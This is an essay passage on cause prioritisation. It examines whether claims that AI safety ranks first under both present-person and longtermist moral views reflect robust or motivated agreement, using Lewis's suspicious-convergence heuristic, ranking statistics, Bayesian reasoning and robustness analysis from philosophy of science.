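# Suspicious convergence between moral views on AI safety priorities

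## What suspicious convergence is

Suspicious convergence occurs when someone claims that one option is best by two different standards, although such agreement is unlikely and the speaker already favoured the option. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time), described the pattern in a 2016 essay. It opens with an invented conversation in which Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that her own concern is human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

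Oliver could be right, since opera gives people pleasure and pleasure is part of welfare. But Eleanor should be wary of the coincidence in his claim. Out of everything a donor could pay for, the thing that does most for the arts would also do most for welfare, and it is the thing Oliver already loved. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to support a conclusion one already wants, would explain his answer at least as well. Lewis thinks Eleanor should take that explanation seriously and discount what Oliver tells her accordingly.

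People who argue for AI safety, the work of preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, often say it is a top priority both for anyone who cares about all future generations and for anyone who cares only about people alive now. How closely this resembles Oliver's answer depends on what the moral views count and on how often two rankings put the same option first.

### The moral views and the claim about AI safety

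*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, defines the total view as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The total is the number of individuals multiplied by their average well-being, so adding a happy life is as good as adding the same amount of happy life to someone who already exists. On this view, the loss from human extinction includes the lives of everyone alive and every good life that would have come later.

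Person-affecting views deny that we have any reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. They differ over whose interests count. Thornley observes that, on a person-affecting view, our obligations can depend on whether the affected people exist now, will actually exist, or would exist whatever we did. The present-person view is the narrowest version. It counts only the interests of people alive today, so it gives no weight to a child born next year. It is a good test case because an argument for AI safety that works on this view doesn't rely on the interests of future generations.

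Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) hold that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, from roughly a century from now onward. The total view quickly leads to longtermism if one expects a large future. Greaves and MacAskill assume the total view for their main argument and relax that assumption later.

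Their estimates for AI show why the total view favors safety spending so strongly. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century at 0.1%, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If the future holds 10^24 beings in expectation, every $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With their most restricted estimate of 10^14 beings, it does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria, their benchmark for helping people in the near term, saves 0.025 lives.

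The present-person view counts only the roughly eight billion people alive now. By simple division, this reduces the AI figure by a factor of about 12,000 on the restricted estimate and more than a hundred trillion on the main one. AI safety might still come first, particularly with a less cautious estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but showing this requires a separate argument that doesn't rely on the size of the future.

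The claim at issue is that the present-person view, longtermism and the total view all put AI safety first. An early, similar claim, not about AI, appeared in the Uehiro Centre's blog post *How important is population ethics* (2014). The post offers a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria with virtual certainty and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone and so prevent all future generations. The total view favours averting the war because of the lost future. Person-affecting views favour it too, because 10% of the seven billion people then alive is 700 million, far more than the 100 million saved from malaria.

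The agreement is real, but it depends on the assumed 10% chance of war. If the chance were 1%, the expected toll among living people would fall to 70 million, and a person-affecting view would favour the malaria programme, while the total view's ranking would not change. The person-affecting ranking switches at about 1.4%. Both views share factual premises about how likely the catastrophe is and how much an action lowers that likelihood, and their agreement can be no more secure than those premises. The example also has only two options, which matters for the statistics below.

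Some writers think the views plainly disagree. EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, argues that if such views are true, effective altruists probably spend far too much on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A major supposed benefit of that spending is that happy people will come into existence, which person-affecting views don't count as a benefit. Someone could accept this argument and still rank AI safety first, since a top priority can receive too much money. But it would be odd to find the agreement obvious when a critic of person-affecting views expects the opposite.

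### Why the best options separate

Lewis explains convergence with a scatterplot. Each dot is an option, such as a charity or a policy, and the two axes show its scores by two different standards. If the standards are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, which Lewis calls no convergence. If the scores match perfectly, the dots lie on a line and the best option by one standard is always the best by the other, which is strong convergence. Most real pairs of standards fall in between, with the dots forming a tilted ellipse, which is weak convergence. For example, people who run fast tend to throw far, but there are many exceptions.

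Lewis thinks that moral theories also converge weakly. Kantians and utilitarians start from very different principles but agree that assault and theft are bad and kindness is good. He suggests this happens because philosophers discard any theory that routinely conflicts with common-sense intuitions, so the remaining theories resemble common sense and therefore one another. Causes converge in a similar way, since what helps the global poor is broadly good for the far future as well.

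So a high score on one standard is some evidence of a high score on the other. The very top option can still differ, partly because of trade-offs. In the general population, people who run well also tend to throw well, but elite sprinters train for sprinting at the expense of throwing, and the correlation can turn negative among the best. A charity that focuses heavily on one goal may likewise do less well on another.

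The rest is chance, which separates the leaders even where no trade-off exists. This argument comes from Lewis's earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which he reposted on his website in 2015. He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two traits are independent. About 2.3% of a normal population lies more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. Among ten people whose intelligence is four standard deviations above the mean, we should therefore expect fewer than one to be two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness. Lewis puts around 500 people at three standard deviations of intelligence, and about eleven of them should be that conscientious. Each of the eleven has a combined score of at least 3 + 2 = 5, against 4 for a typical member of the most intelligent ten. The richest person is therefore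 likely to be very intelligent, but not among the most intelligent.

If scores are normally distributed, an option that is z standard deviations above average on one standard has an expected score of r × z on the other, where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.5, an option at +4 on one standard has an expected score of +2 on the other, which would still beat about 97% of options. (Lewis states the rule with the square of r, but this is a mistake, and his worked figures fit r.) The best option by one standard will usually be good by the other, but rarely the best.

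Lewis names three things that make it more likely that the same option is best by different standards. The first is a short list of options. If the only choices were to fund the opera or to punch people in the face, the opera would win on almost any standard. The second is a high correlation between the standards. It is unsurprising if the best runner over 100 metres is also the best over 200, but it would be strange if the same athlete also threw the discus furthest. The third, which Lewis credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is heavy tails. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are fairly common, as they are for wealth. The idea is that the ellipse then stretches towards a point, with few rivals near the leader.

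Heavy tails make it more likely that one option leads on both standards only if the same options tend to sit far out on both axes. Whether one option leads on both depends only on the two rankings, and stretching an axis doesn't change them. *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* similarly argues that independent heavy-tailed scores show no tendency to peak together, and that joint extremes require a shared shock, a common cause or feedback between the two. The essay's example of feedback is Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose bodybuilding titles made him a celebrity. His celebrity led to film roles, which helped him become governor two decades later.

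The present-person view and the total view have an obvious common reason to agree on AI safety, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every future life. Between two actions whose only effect is to lower the chance of extinction over the next few years, the one that lowers it more is better on both views, so the convergence is strong within that narrow set of actions.

The convergence weakens once actions have other effects, or once the catastrophe is something other than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill worry about an authoritarian state that uses superintelligent AI to fix its rule in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Many people alive today might survive that, though worse off, while the harm to later generations could be immense. An AI takeover that removed humanity also need not leave the future empty. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the AIs might settle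 the stars in great numbers and might have moral status themselves. On the total view, one then has to ask how well their lives would go, a question that does not arise on the present-person view.

### The chance of a shared winner

With two options and normally distributed scores, the chance that one of them wins on both standards has an exact formula. Call the options A and B. They have a shared winner when A beats B on both standards or B beats A on both. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how far two rankings agree, captures this. *Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho for normal location-scale and skew-normal scale mixture* (2024) defines it through two independent draws from the same distribution: tau is four times the probability that the first draw falls below the second on both variables, minus one. The first draw is equally likely to lie above the second on both, so the probability that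 the rankings agree is twice as large, which works out at (1 + tau)/2. For normal scores with correlation r, *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives tau = (2/π) arcsin(r). Putting the pieces together:

chance of a shared winner = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the same expression. It equals 0.5, a coin toss, at r = 0, 0.67 at r = 0.5, and 0.86 at r = 0.9. Because only ranks matter, the formula also holds for very lopsided scores if some rescaling of each axis, such as taking logarithms, makes the pair jointly normal.

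Two options are the easy case. With n options and no correlation the chance is 1/n, since the winner by one standard is a random pick by the other. For more than two correlated options no simple formula exists, and Gwern estimated the chances by simulation:

| Number of options | Chance of a shared winner, r = 0 | Chance of a shared winner, r = 0.25 | Correlation needed for even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
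| 2 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.783 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.846 |

With a hundred options, two moral views need a correlation of about 0.91 between their ratings to have an even chance of sharing a top choice. A modest correlation also raises the odds above chance, and by a larger factor as the list grows. At r = 0.25, a shared top choice is 1.8 times as likely as by chance with ten options and 2.2 times as likely with twenty, although its absolute probability falls from about 18% to 11%.

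These figures can support either side of the argument about AI safety. If two moral views correlate at 0.8, someone comparing "work on AI safety" with a handful of broad alternatives should expect the same option to rank first under both views more often than not, but someone comparing a hundred specific projects should not. The correlation between two moral views over real options is unknown, and the number of options depends on how finely they are divided. Gwern also warns that asking whether an option ranks exactly first on several measures treats a close second as a complete failure, so requiring this may rule out the best all-round candidate.

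### Turning suspicion into a calculation

How much should Oliver's say-so move Eleanor? Let q be the chance, before anyone speaks, that one option really is best on both views. Let a be the chance that an advocate claims so if it is true, and b the chance that the advocate claims so if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the claim is true, once the advocate has made it:

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

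The following inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose a shared winner is unlikely (q = 0.1) and an advocate would announce a true one nine times in ten (a = 0.9). If the advocate is partisan enough to announce a false one half the time (b = 0.5), hearing the claim raises Eleanor's probability that it is true from 0.1 to 0.17. If the advocate would rarely announce a false one (b = 0.05), her probability rises to 0.67. If a shared winner was likely from the start (q = 0.6), her probability rises to 0.73 even with the partisan advocate.

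The speaker affects the posterior through the ratio of a to b. Someone who would make the claim whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so the claim carries no information, however sincere it is. The scatterplot statistics affect the posterior through q. For example, ten options at a correlation of 0.25 give q = 0.18, and the posterior for the partisan advocate's claim is then 0.28.

A high b can arise without self-deception. In the discussion beneath Lewis's essay, the head of Giving What We Can, an organisation then known for its work on global poverty, said that because of her position, event organisers had asked her to argue that poverty was the most important cause, though she was deeply uncertain. Her audience could easily have assumed she believed what she had been asked to argue, and she thought that people who argue one side often enough may come to believe it.

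The calculation covers only the fact that someone makes the claim. The reasons they give are further evidence, and strong reasons can outweigh a low starting probability. But advocates choose which reasons to give. Lewis compares Oliver to a Christian apologist presenting the case for God to an undecided listener. Even if each argument is sound as far as it goes, the listener should discount the overall impression, because the apologist has probably selected arguments that favour her side.

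### How far the heuristic reaches

Lewis grants that it would be a fallacy to conclude from Oliver's partisanship alone that he is wrong. In most cases, Lewis advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, because she may have misjudged him, and even a biased speaker can know things she doesn't. Lewis is wary of open accusations of bias, since they are easy to make and the other side can always return them. He offers some ways to tell bias from inside knowledge, such as checking which considerations people encountered first.

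Knowing that the same option is unlikely to be best for both the arts and welfare is not enough to identify the best option for welfare. If Eleanor knew only how options scored for the arts, the opera would still be her best single guess for welfare, though it would very likely be wrong. To find a better option, she would need to assess effects on welfare directly.

The heuristic applies most strongly to claims that one option is best by several different standards. Lewis gives the example of people who claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He finds it hard to believe that one diet tops all four lists. A more modest defender might say that it is best for animals and generally better than the alternatives for the environment and health, but worse on taste. Lewis finds this claim much less suspect and much closer to the truth. Under weak convergence,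 we should expect the top choice for one cause to usually be a good choice for another, which is why he thinks people in different causes should approve of most of each other's work. It is therefore far easier to accept that AI safety does a lot of good even if only living people count than that it is the best use of resources on that assumption.

Agreement on a large class of options is also less surprising than agreement on one, as Lewis accepted when a reader objected that many different diets are vegan. AI safety is a large class that includes technical research, regulation and outright delay, so two moral views could both put it first while disagreeing about what to do within it. Lewis raises the same issue for animal charities. If their main value lay in their effect on the far future, one would expect the animal charities that are best for the far future to differ from those that help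 animals most today, yet advocates tend to recommend the same ones on both grounds.

Most of his examples concern commitments that people held before they cared about the far future. Someone supports charities for the global poor or for animals, accepts that the far future is overwhelmingly important, and concludes that the same charities are best for the far future too. Others become effective altruists and conclude that the career they already had is the right one. He also mentions enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival) who conclude that it is a leading way to do good. It bothers him that in these cases a major change of belief doesn't change what people do and only gives them new reasons for doing it. People also tend to end their arguments before examining the option they favour. A defender of poverty charities will say that direct work on the far future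 is speculative, but won't ask whether the long-run effects of poverty charities are any less speculative.

Greaves and MacAskill use the heuristic in this original direction. They allow that handing out bednets might be the best way to improve the far future but call it unlikely, and they quote Lewis's phrase in a footnote to explain why. Lewis admitted that he had made such arguments himself in favor of global poverty work, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was really based on the merits.

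He also admitted that he found no good examples among people who already worked on the far future. He attributed this to either his own bias or a selection effect. On the second explanation, few people had heard of such causes, and those who had were unusually well informed and so made fewer errors.

The claim about AI safety runs in the opposite direction from Lewis's examples. Its typical advocate starts with a priority that the far future supports, then says that people alive today have just as much reason to share it. The statistical argument applies whichever standard came first. The motive also remains, since a longtermist who wants allies has good reason to hope that the present-person view agrees. If selection was the right explanation in 2016, it offers less protection now, because AI safety is a far more familiar cause than it was when Lewis looked for examples.

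## How to tell robust agreement from convenient agreement

Agreement between moral views is robust if it would hold regardless of what the advocate hoped to find, and convenient if it depends on that hope. The two can look identical, because someone who has compared dozens of options on both the present-person view and the total view may make the same claim about AI safety as someone who has compared none.

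Five tests help distinguish robust agreement from convenient agreement. They concern how strong the claim is, whether the arguments for it are independent, whether the views disagree about the options where they should, in what order people came to their beliefs, and whether the recommendation changes when its inputs do. Each test can mislead, and a claim can fail one and still be true.

### Good on both views, or best on both?

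Weak convergence makes it likely that AI safety is good on the present-person view, but not that it is best. People can wrongly infer the second claim from the first because the same fact seems to support both. Extinction would kill about eight billion living people, so preventing it would be very good for them. But whether preventing it is the best way to help them also depends on what else the money would buy.

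A reader can also ask which alternatives the advocate scored on the present-person view. An advocate who scored none is using the longtermist score as a proxy for the present-person score. Lewis doesn't rule this out, because some things are so hard to estimate directly that a proxy does better, and he suggests choosing whichever tracks the true values more closely. But benefits to living people are usually easier to estimate than benefits to the far future, since researchers can run trials to measure effects such as the deaths that bednets prevent. An advocate who estimates them from the longtermist score therefore needs a special defence for doing so.

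An advocate can pass this test by choosing milder words. Someone who calls AI safety "a high priority" on the present-person view, but asks for a budget that only the best option would deserve, is in practice claiming that it is the best option. The test can also be too strict. If AI safety did 99% as much good for living people as the best option, calling it the best would be false, but the error would do almost no harm.

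### Independent routes and shared premises

In philosophy of science, robustness analysis means checking whether a result holds up when people reach it in different ways. The idea comes from ecology, where any model simple enough to solve contains false assumptions, so a biologist needs some way to tell whether a result reflects nature or only the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that if they lead to similar results, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result the models share is more likely to reflect nature than the simplifications in any one of them.

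His example concerns species in an uncertain environment. One model has two distinct habitats, another has a continuous range of conditions, and a third adds a simple genetic system that the other two lack. All three imply that such species evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions.

Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea to measurements, experiments and theories, and gave a simple argument for why it works. If each step of an argument has probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a chain of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. A chain of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, has about a 60% chance of being sound. But if m independent arguments each support the conclusion, and each has probability p of failing, the probability that they all fail is p^m. Three arguments that each have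 a 40% chance of failing have a 6.4% chance of all failing.

Everything depends on the word "independent". Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where people presume independence and are wrong. A small extension of his arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that all m arguments also rely on one common premise, which has probability s of being false. The probability that they all fail is then

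s + (1 − s)p^m

If s = 0.2, the probability that all three arguments above fail is about 25%, not 6.4%. Adding a hundred more arguments of the same kind could not bring that probability below 20%.

Levins's own paper contains an example of agreement that comes from a shared flaw. A standard equation for the growth of one species implies that a higher natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population, and so does a quite different model with many predators and prey. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes a population that has grown too large crash faster. Nobody intended that when defining the growth rate, and it may not be true of real species. Adding a term for outside predation to the simpler equation can reverse the result. Levins therefore calls the theorem fragile, although two models support it.

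In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a critique of Levins. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) summarizes their argument. Someone comparing models may know that at least one is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only in the first case, and people turn to robustness analysis precisely because they don't know that any of their models is true. Orzack and Sober also objected that models built around a shared biological assumption cannot be independent. Schupbach quotes this passage in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Levins replied that observation still helps, both in choosing the shared assumption and in testing what follows from it.

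Weisberg's answer is to be more careful about what the agreement supports. When several models share a result, one should look for the common structure that produces it. His example is the Volterra principle, according to which a pesticide that kills both predators and prey will increase the prey relative to the predators. This holds in the simplest model, and it still holds after one adds a limit on the number of prey and then a limit on how much each predator can eat, even though these changes destroy other features of the original model. In all these models, predator numbers depend mostly on how fast the prey grow, and prey numbers depend mostly on how fast the predators die. The robust result is therefore conditional. If an ecosystem has this structure, the pesticide will have that effect, other things being equal. The agreement does not establish that a particular ecosystem has the structure,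 and the surest way to find out is to observe the ecosystem directly.

Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* gives two usual conditions for a successful argument from convergence: genuinely different starting points, and varied, independent paths from them. The present-person view and the total view do start in different places, but both rely on the same estimates of the risk from AI and of how far a given action would reduce it. Their agreement supports the claim that AI safety comes first on both views if extinction from AI is likely enough, soon enough and cheap enough to prevent. It is not evidence that the "if" clause is true. Moral philosophy can't determine whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and agreement from more moral views that take the same estimate as given would add no evidence about the size of the risk.

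Strict independence may be too much to demand, though. Schupbach points out that some of the best cases in science don't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried the pollen of other plants, which ruled out the shape of the original grains as the cause. Then he tried inorganic matter, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force. The experiments were nearly identical in most respects, so a hidden fault in one would probably have affected the others. In Schupbach's view each new one still counted, because it eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

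For AI safety, this gives a more usable test than requiring full independence. The agreement has at least two rival explanations. The advocate may want it, or both views may rely on the same mistaken estimate of risk. Another argument from the same advocate, using the same estimate, rules out neither explanation. A similar estimate based on different evidence, from someone who would rather the risk were small, would count against both.

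Philosophers still dispute how much robustness can show. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a demonstration that a model implies a result, because the implication is a fact of logic that the reasoner would already know. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. When they find that they can derive a result without a doubtful assumption, they can reasonably become more confident that the remaining assumptions produce it. He claims only that their confidence should rise, not that it should end up high. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the same distinction and adds that high confidence would require showing that the result is independent of every false assumption.

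If the case for AI safety holds without counting future people, it is stronger because it no longer relies on an assumption that many people reject. It still depends on the estimate of risk.

Two moral views can share a premise without their agreement being suspicious. Kantians and utilitarians who recommend bednets both rely on the premise that bednets prevent malaria, and this is fine because the evidence for it is good. Looking for shared premises can therefore identify which premise needs evidence, but it can't show that an agreement is false.

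### Whether moral theories climb the same mountain

Derek Parfit took a more hopeful view of agreement between moral theories. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of all three theories pick out the same principles, and that their defenders are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If theories with different starting points reach the same principles, that is some reason to believe there is a moral truth to be found.

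Lewis points out that philosophers discard theories that clash with common sense. This undermines the inference from agreement, because the surviving theories agree as a result of that selection.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of someone who steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which read 300 pounds. The person should believe the reading, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the scales were faulty in the same way. Harris stresses that this inference works because the person's weight causes the readings and the scales have no reason to share a fault. She doubts that scientific models are like this, since nothing in the world causes a model to yield its result as a weight causes a reading. On Lewis's account, moral theories are like scales that a shopkeeper has adjusted until they agreed with the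 scale in the window, so their later agreement shows mainly that the shopkeeper adjusted them well.

If common intuitions are a good guide to morality, theories that fit them are too. But if three theories agree because they all fit the same intuitions, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence rather than three.

Parfit's argument also relies on a shared premise, that everyone has strong enough impartial reasons to will the principles that would make things go best. He needs this premise to get from Kantianism to consequentialism, and someone who thinks personal reasons can decisively outweigh impartial ones need not accept it. The agreement he finds is also between his improved versions of the theories, not the versions most of their defenders hold.

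Even if Parfit is right, his result doesn't carry over to AI safety. His three theories differ mainly over what makes an act wrong, while the present-person view and the total view differ over whose interests count. Philosophers have also been less strict about rejecting views on future people that conflict with common sense, since they still defend several whose implications many people find repellent. We should therefore expect less agreement on AI safety priorities than between Kantians and utilitarians on theft. Any agreement we did find would also be harder to explain as a result of philosophers rejecting theories that conflict with common sense.

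### Evidence of truth and reasons to act

Agreement can be useful even when it is poor evidence of truth. Suppose a donor doesn't know which of two moral views is correct. If one option scores higher than another on both views, she should prefer it however she divides her confidence between them, so she doesn't have to settle a dispute in population ethics before giving. This holds even if the views aren't independent. The agreement protects her against choosing the wrong moral view, but not against a mistake about the risk, which would mislead her on both views.

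Moral uncertainty also weakens the motive for claiming that one option is best on both views. Suppose three projects score 10 and 2, 2 and 10, and 7 and 7 on two views, and the scores are comparable. A donor who gives the views equal weight gets averages of 6, 6 and 7, so she should fund the third project even though it is best on neither view. Whether scores from different moral views are comparable is contentious, and if the total view's numbers are thousands of times larger, that view will dominate the average. Lewis mentions moral trade as another way to cooperate without sharing a top choice. People with different values exchange support so that each gets more of what they care about.

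There are legitimate reasons to tell people with different moral views that they can all support AI safety. But the usefulness of a common platform is not evidence that it is the best option according to each view.

### When the two rankings should match

A little algebra shows when to expect agreement. It is original and not taken from the literature. Suppose that an option costs c and cuts the probability of extinction by d. It may also have other benefits for people alive today, b, and other long-run benefits, v. Let N be the value that extinction would destroy on the present-person view, and V the value it would destroy on the longtermist view. Then

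present-person score = (dN + b)/c

longtermist score = (dV + v)/c

If b and v are zero for every option, the scores are N and V, each multiplied by d/c. The two rankings are then identical, so it is not suspicious that the same option comes first in both.

Suppose one option cuts more risk per dollar, by an amount g, and its rival provides more of the other benefits per dollar. The rival is better on the present-person view if its advantage in b/c is greater than gN, and better on the longtermist view if its advantage in v/c is greater than gV. Since V is far larger than N, a rival can easily meet the first condition without meeting the second.

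Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for bednets comes to 250 lives saved per $1 million. To match this on the present-person view, which counts the eight billion people alive, an AI safety programme must cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 32 million for every $1 million. On their most restricted estimate of the future, 10^14 lives, it needs to cut the risk by only 1 in 400 billion, provided that the long-run benefits of bednets are worth no more than the 250 lives. The views disagree about any programme that falls between these two thresholds, which differ by a factor of 12,500.

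Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety falls inside this gap. They put the risk at 0.1% and assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of it, so each $1 million reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million. That saves 80 living people in expectation, against 250 for bednets. AI safety is therefore far better than bednets on the longtermist view but about three times worse on the present-person view. If the risk were 1%, AI safety would be ahead on both views.

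The same algebra gives the correlation between the two rankings' scores. Suppose that d/c, b/c and v/c vary independently across options. Let S be the share of the variation in present-person scores that comes from differences in extinction risk, and let T be the corresponding share for longtermist scores. Then

r = √(S × T)

If risk reduction accounts for almost all of the variation in longtermist scores (T close to 1) but only a quarter of it in present-person scores (S = 0.25), the correlation is about 0.5. In Gwern's simulations, two rankings of ten options need a correlation of 0.783 to have even odds of sharing a winner. With T close to 1, S would have to be at least 0.61, so extinction risk would have to explain most of the variation in how good the options are for people alive today. That might be true of ten AI safety projects, but it is much less likely for a list that includes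 vaccines, clean air and cancer research. If options with large b also tend to have large v, the correlation will be higher than the formula implies.

The two views can also rank options differently when the options' only benefit is to reduce extinction risk. People alive today lose nothing from a catastrophe that happens after they are dead, so on the present-person view, d should count only the risk reduction that arrives within their lifetimes. A project that trains researchers whose work will reduce risk in sixty years may therefore rank far above an emergency measure on the longtermist view and far below it on the present-person view.

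### Options that should divide the views

A dividing option is an action that two moral views should rank differently. Someone who has honestly scored a long list of options on both views will almost certainly have found some, because some options on the list will have a large b or v. An advocate who can't name one has probably not made the comparison.

Refuges, for example, divide the two views. A well-stocked shelter could let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and later rebuild civilisation. On the longtermist view this could be nearly as good as preventing the catastrophe, since most of the value lies in the generations to come, whereas on the present-person view it saves a few thousand people out of eight billion. A programme against AI-assisted fraud divides the views the other way, because it would help many people now and probably matter little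 in a thousand years.

In Schupbach's terms, dividing options are the experiments that separate the rival explanations of an agreement. An advocate who is following the scores should change their recommendations when the view changes, for example by ranking a refuge lower when only living people count. One who is following a preference will find that everything on the original list is good for living people too. The best sign that advocates are following the scores is a recommendation against their own interests, such as a longtermist group telling a donor with the present-person view not to fund part of its own programme.

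An advocate can pass this test by giving up something minor. An advocate may also know of many options on which the two views disagree, but nobody has asked about them. Disagreement over refuges also doesn't show whether both views have the same top choice.

Environmental ethics has an older case. In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), the philosopher Bryan Norton proposed the "convergence hypothesis" that people who value nature for the sake of humans and people who value it for its own sake will end up supporting the same policies, provided that the first group takes a broad and long view of human interests. The agreement relies on a shared factual premise, that human welfare depends over the long run on healthy ecosystems. Convergence is unsurprising where that premise holds, but the two groups should support different policies where it fails.

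In a 2000 paper, Ben Minteer and Robert Manning tested the hypothesis by surveying Vermont residents about the management of a national forest. The residents held a variety of ethical positions but broadly agreed on policy. This is good evidence that people with different values can cooperate, but weaker evidence that the values themselves lead to the same policies. If someone holds both human-centred and nature-centred values, their answers don't show which policies either set of values would support alone.

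Brian Steverson (1995) looked for a case where human-centred ethics and an ethics that values species for their own sake would disagree, and found one in species with no human use. Only the second view gives a reason to spend money on saving them. A defender of the agreement can reply that nobody can be sure a species is useless, so even the human-centred group should save it as a precaution. This reply restores the agreement in many cases, but only by adding another factual premise. It is weakest when a species is expensive to save and ecologists have good reason to think it dispensable.

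### Who believed what first

If an agreement is robust, people should be able to reach it from either moral view. Someone who starts with the present-person view and has never taken an interest in the far future should conclude that AI safety is a priority about as readily as a longtermist who later considers the interests of living people. If nearly everyone who defends the agreement was a longtermist first, that suggests they had already reached the conclusion before they considered the present-person view.

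In a note, Lewis suggests three ways to tell bias from inside knowledge. The one closest to AI safety compares people by order of exposure. In his example, some people encountered the opera before they thought about human welfare, and others did the reverse. If those who met the opera first are more likely to call it best for welfare, there is bias on one side or the other. The second way is to watch how people move between causes. If better reasoners tend to move from one cause to another, that is evidence for the cause they move to. The third is to check whether insiders do better on related questions, such as predicting where expert opinion will go, as they should if they really know more.

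Migration between causes should be judged by the rate at which people switch, not the number who do. Lewis had the tentative impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than moved back, and that those working on the far future were better informed. But he suggested that the migration might have nothing to do with the merits, since poverty charities are much better known and most people meet them first. If 900 people start with global poverty and 100 with AI safety, and a tenth of each group changes its mind, 90 people will move towards AI safety and only 10 away from it, even though the arguments on each side are equally persuasive.

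A similar problem arises when someone looks within the AI safety movement for people who hold the present-person view. They will find some who sincerely say that concern for living people brought them there, but they will miss those who considered the same arguments and went to work on malaria instead.

Even a clear difference by order of exposure would only help estimate how likely an advocate is to make the claim when it is false, which is one input to Eleanor's calculation. Individual cases are especially hard to judge. For example, Oliver may insist that he studied human welfare first and came to the opera afterwards. Lewis thinks many such claims, perhaps most, are mistaken, but that it is hard to tell which.

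### Changing the moral view or the risk

A recommendation that comes from a calculation should change when the inputs change enough, and the figures above can show where this happens. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and compares AI safety with bednets, which save 250 lives per $1 million.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | Living people saved per $1 million | Better option on the present-person view | Future lives saved per $1 million (restricted estimate) | Better option on the longtermist view |
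| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 8 | Bednets | 100,000 | AI safety |
| 0.1% | 80 | Bednets | 1 million | AI safety |
| 1% | 800 | AI safety | 10 million | AI safety |
| 10% | 8,000 | AI safety | 100 million | AI safety |

On the present-person view, AI safety stops being the best priority if the risk is below about 0.3%. The true threshold is higher, because a catastrophe late in the century would come after many people alive today had died. An advocate who says that AI safety is best for living people should be able to say how low the risk would have to be for it to stop being best. It is a bad sign if there is no such level, or if the advocate has never thought about it.

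Giving the same answer at every level of risk proves little by itself. AI safety wins throughout the longtermist column, even though the risk changes by a factor of a thousand, because its margin is so large. A longtermist who never changes their answer is therefore reading the table correctly. An answer is suspicious if it stays the same when the calculation implies that it should change.

People can also hide a lack of sensitivity by changing two inputs at once. Suppose an advocate lowers the estimated risk from 1% to 0.1%, and in the same year comes to believe that $1 billion would remove 10% of it instead of 1%. The number of living people saved per $1 million is still 800, and AI safety still beats bednets. Either revision might be reasonable, since new evidence could lower the risk estimate and a maturing field could learn to spend money better. But a risk isn't easier to reduce just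 because it is lower, so there is no obvious reason for the two beliefs to move together. If they keep doing so, and always by enough to protect the recommendation, the most likely explanation is that the advocate's support for the recommendation is influencing the estimates.

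## How one preference can align separate beliefs

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this pattern in the debate over nuclear testing. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he observed that people who wanted to ban the tests tended to believe that testing seriously endangered health, would do little to improve weapons, and increased international tension. People who opposed a ban usually took the opposite view on all three.

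These questions have little to do with one another. The number of cancers that fallout causes doesn't depend on whether a test leads to a better warhead, so one would expect many people to think testing was dangerous but useful to the military, or harmless but pointless. If opinion had split evenly on each question and the answers had been unrelated, only a quarter of people would have favoured the same side on all three.

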